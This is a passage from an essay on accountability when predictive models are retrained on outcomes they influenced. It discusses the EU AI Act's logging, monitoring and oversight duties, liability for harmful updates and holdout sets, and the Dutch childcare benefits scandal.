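An audit can therefore have consequences without measuring a programme's effect. The inspectors showed that areas chose people inconsistently and that the department could not demonstrate a benefit. That is a good enough reason to stop a programme that singles people out for police attention, even though the inspectors did not show that the list caused more harm than good.

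### What European law requires

The EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep some of these records once its postponed rules apply. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their life, including events that help identify a risk or a substantial modification.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep those logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that kept them for only six months and retrained its alarm once a year would have deleted half of the year's alerts before the developer needed them. Six months is also too short for a school that wants to know whether a warning helped a pupil graduate. Automatic logs also miss a lot. They can show that an alert appeared at 3:10, but not that a nurse came at 3:15 unless somebody enters it.

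The provider's duty is broader. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, it must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, consider interactions with other AI systems. Deployers may supply the data. The requirement to consider interactions could have covered the surgical risk score whose update disrupted a ward alarm. Recital 155, reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, gives the risks from systems that keep learning after release as one reason for the duty. But a provider could read "performance" as accuracy, and the article does not mention a comparison group. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, and could use the template to ask for responses and baseline risk.

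Authorities can examine the model more closely than most customers can. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge compliance and the other evidence has proved insufficient. The data matter more than the code for detecting naive updating, because the developer's code may be faultless. An authority could detect the problem from the training data if those data recorded which version of the model was in use for each patient. It would have to get data on responses and outcomes from the hospital, which must cooperate under Article 26.

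Checking for bias often requires sensitive personal data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for some of this processing.

The police's duty to monitor a system and report on it does not cover "sensitive operational data", and neither does the provider's duty to collect data from them. The exception is reasonable because a record of tonight's patrols could help a burglar. But to correct for uneven patrols, a developer needs to know where officers went, so the exception can leave the developer without this data in a field where the feedback loop may be strong. The authorities that oversee these systems still have their own powers under Article 74, which assigns police systems to data protection authorities or bodies with similar independence. A forecast that only ranks places may fall outside all of these rules, because the Act's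 list of high-risk police uses concerns people.

A police force could release patrol records after a few months, once they no longer endanger an operation. Alternatively, it could let the supervising authority calculate the weights and give the developer only the weights. Either option would make retraining safer without exposing current plans.

### Answering, paying and repairing

A person can be accountable for a change in three ways. She answers for it if she has to explain it to people entitled to question and judge her. She is liable for it if the law can make her pay compensation or a penalty. She may also have to put it right by repairing the system and helping the people it harmed. These duties can fall to different people. For example, an engineer may have to explain an update while her employer pays for the damage and the hospital looks after the patients.

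In the harmful retraining on the ward, for example, replacing the score of 50% with one of 10% raised the share of patients in shock from 10% to 42%. The person who approved the release should explain which test it passed, and the hospital should explain how long it took to notice the harm.

Liability depends on whether a patient can show that the update harmed her. If everyone who would have gone into shock under the old version also did so under the new one, the update caused 32 of every 42 cases, or 76%. In a court that decides by what is more likely than not, each of the 42 patients might win, including the ten whom the update did not harm. If a milder update raised the share of patients who go into shock from 10% to 15%, it would cause only one case in three. No patient could then prove her claim this way, although the update would have harmed five in every hundred. A regulator could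 still impose a penalty for this harm, because it can rely on the total number harmed without identifying the victims.

Correcting a harmful change would mean restoring the old version, following up the affected patients and marking their records so that the next version is not trained on them, and paying compensation does none of these things.

A decision not to retrain is harder to trace than a change, because a change log contains only changes. Suppose a welfare office learns that its model wrongly flags 1,000 people a year from one group for investigation, and does nothing for 18 months. It will have caused 1,500 needless investigations, with no entry in the log. The office should also record decisions to leave a system alone, with its reasons and the date it learned of the problem.

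The refusal may be justified, because retraining on the office's own investigations could strengthen the bias, and a proper correction might take months of random inspections. But that doesn't justify using the model unchanged, since the office could raise the threshold or suspend the model in the meantime. Article 26 of the AI Act similarly requires a deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, to tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and to suspend the system's use.

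Someone harmed in a holdout set has a different complaint, because the system was withheld from her on purpose. In the pre-eclampsia example, about 226 to 241 of the held-out women would develop the condition, about 17 to 32 of them because they had no score. For any one of the women who became ill, the chance that the missing score was the cause is only about 7% to 13%, so hardly any of them could win a claim that required proof of cause.

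Yet the hospital knew before it started that some women would be harmed for the benefit of others. The people who approved the lottery should answer for it, not the midwife who followed it. It would also be fair to compensate every held-out woman who develops the condition, without asking her to prove anything. The hospital would pay perhaps ten times as many women as the holdout harmed, and should include this cost when it decides how large to make the held-out group.

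### The Dutch benefits scandal

These duties were not met with the Dutch childcare benefits model, which treated nationality as a risk factor. Officials also demanded full repayment from parents over small errors, which drove many families into debt.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote a memo saying that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The memo concerned a fraud investigation into clients of a childminding agency, not the model, so it is evidence that the office ignored warnings but not of what anyone knew about the software.

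The tax office could have removed nationality from the model, ministers and parliament could have softened the repayment rules, and the administrative courts could have interpreted those rules less strictly, as the highest of them did in October 2019. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, criticised all four and concluded that they had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

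The government took political responsibility for this by resigning in January 2021. That month, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax office's conduct. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had found in 2020 that the office's use of nationality, including in the risk model, was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the office €2.75 million. Such fines go to the treasury, so the money stayed within the state. Separately, the government promised at least €30,000 in compensation to each parent it recognised as a victim, then took years to work through the claims.

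Even after a resignation or a fine, someone still needed records of each score, and of what officials did because of it, to tell a family why the model had flagged them and to pay back the family's debts. A deployment audit needs the same records.

### "Nobody controlled the loop"

People who run such systems have a serious defence, because each of them did an ordinary job and the harm came from the combination. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The engineer refitted the model as instructed, the hospital installed an approved update, and the nurses reasonably gave less attention to patients with low scores. The supplier estimated a baseline risk of 64% because nobody had told it that one nurse had replaced the team, so it would be unfair to blame the supplier.

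A person can answer for part of the loop without controlling all of it. The manager who changed the staffing could tell the supplier without understanding the model, and the supplier did not have to run the ward to ask each year whether the response had changed. If the contract required neither of them to share this information, the people who negotiated it should explain why.

Ignorance is also a weaker excuse now. Lum and Isaac described the policing loop in 2016, and Liley and colleagues described naive updating in 2021. A developer who now retrains a model on outcomes it has influenced, without checking for this, has overlooked a known hazard. She may still be unable to predict the size of the effect, which is a reason to release the new version on a few wards first.

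The law could let a patient claim full compensation from either the provider or the hospital before they agree on who was at fault, and leave them to divide the cost later. She would not have to investigate a system she cannot inspect. But this could make small providers liable for mistakes on wards they have never seen and drive some out of the market, so a fair division would depend on who had kept the records and who had failed to pass on a change.

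Organisations often respond to the problem by naming one responsible person. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, her authority to decide, the events that require her to step in, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For a retrained alarm, the reviewer also needs the version history, the outcomes from any holdout set and the power to block a release. If a hospital gives her the title without these, she will be held responsible for changes she had no way to review or prevent.
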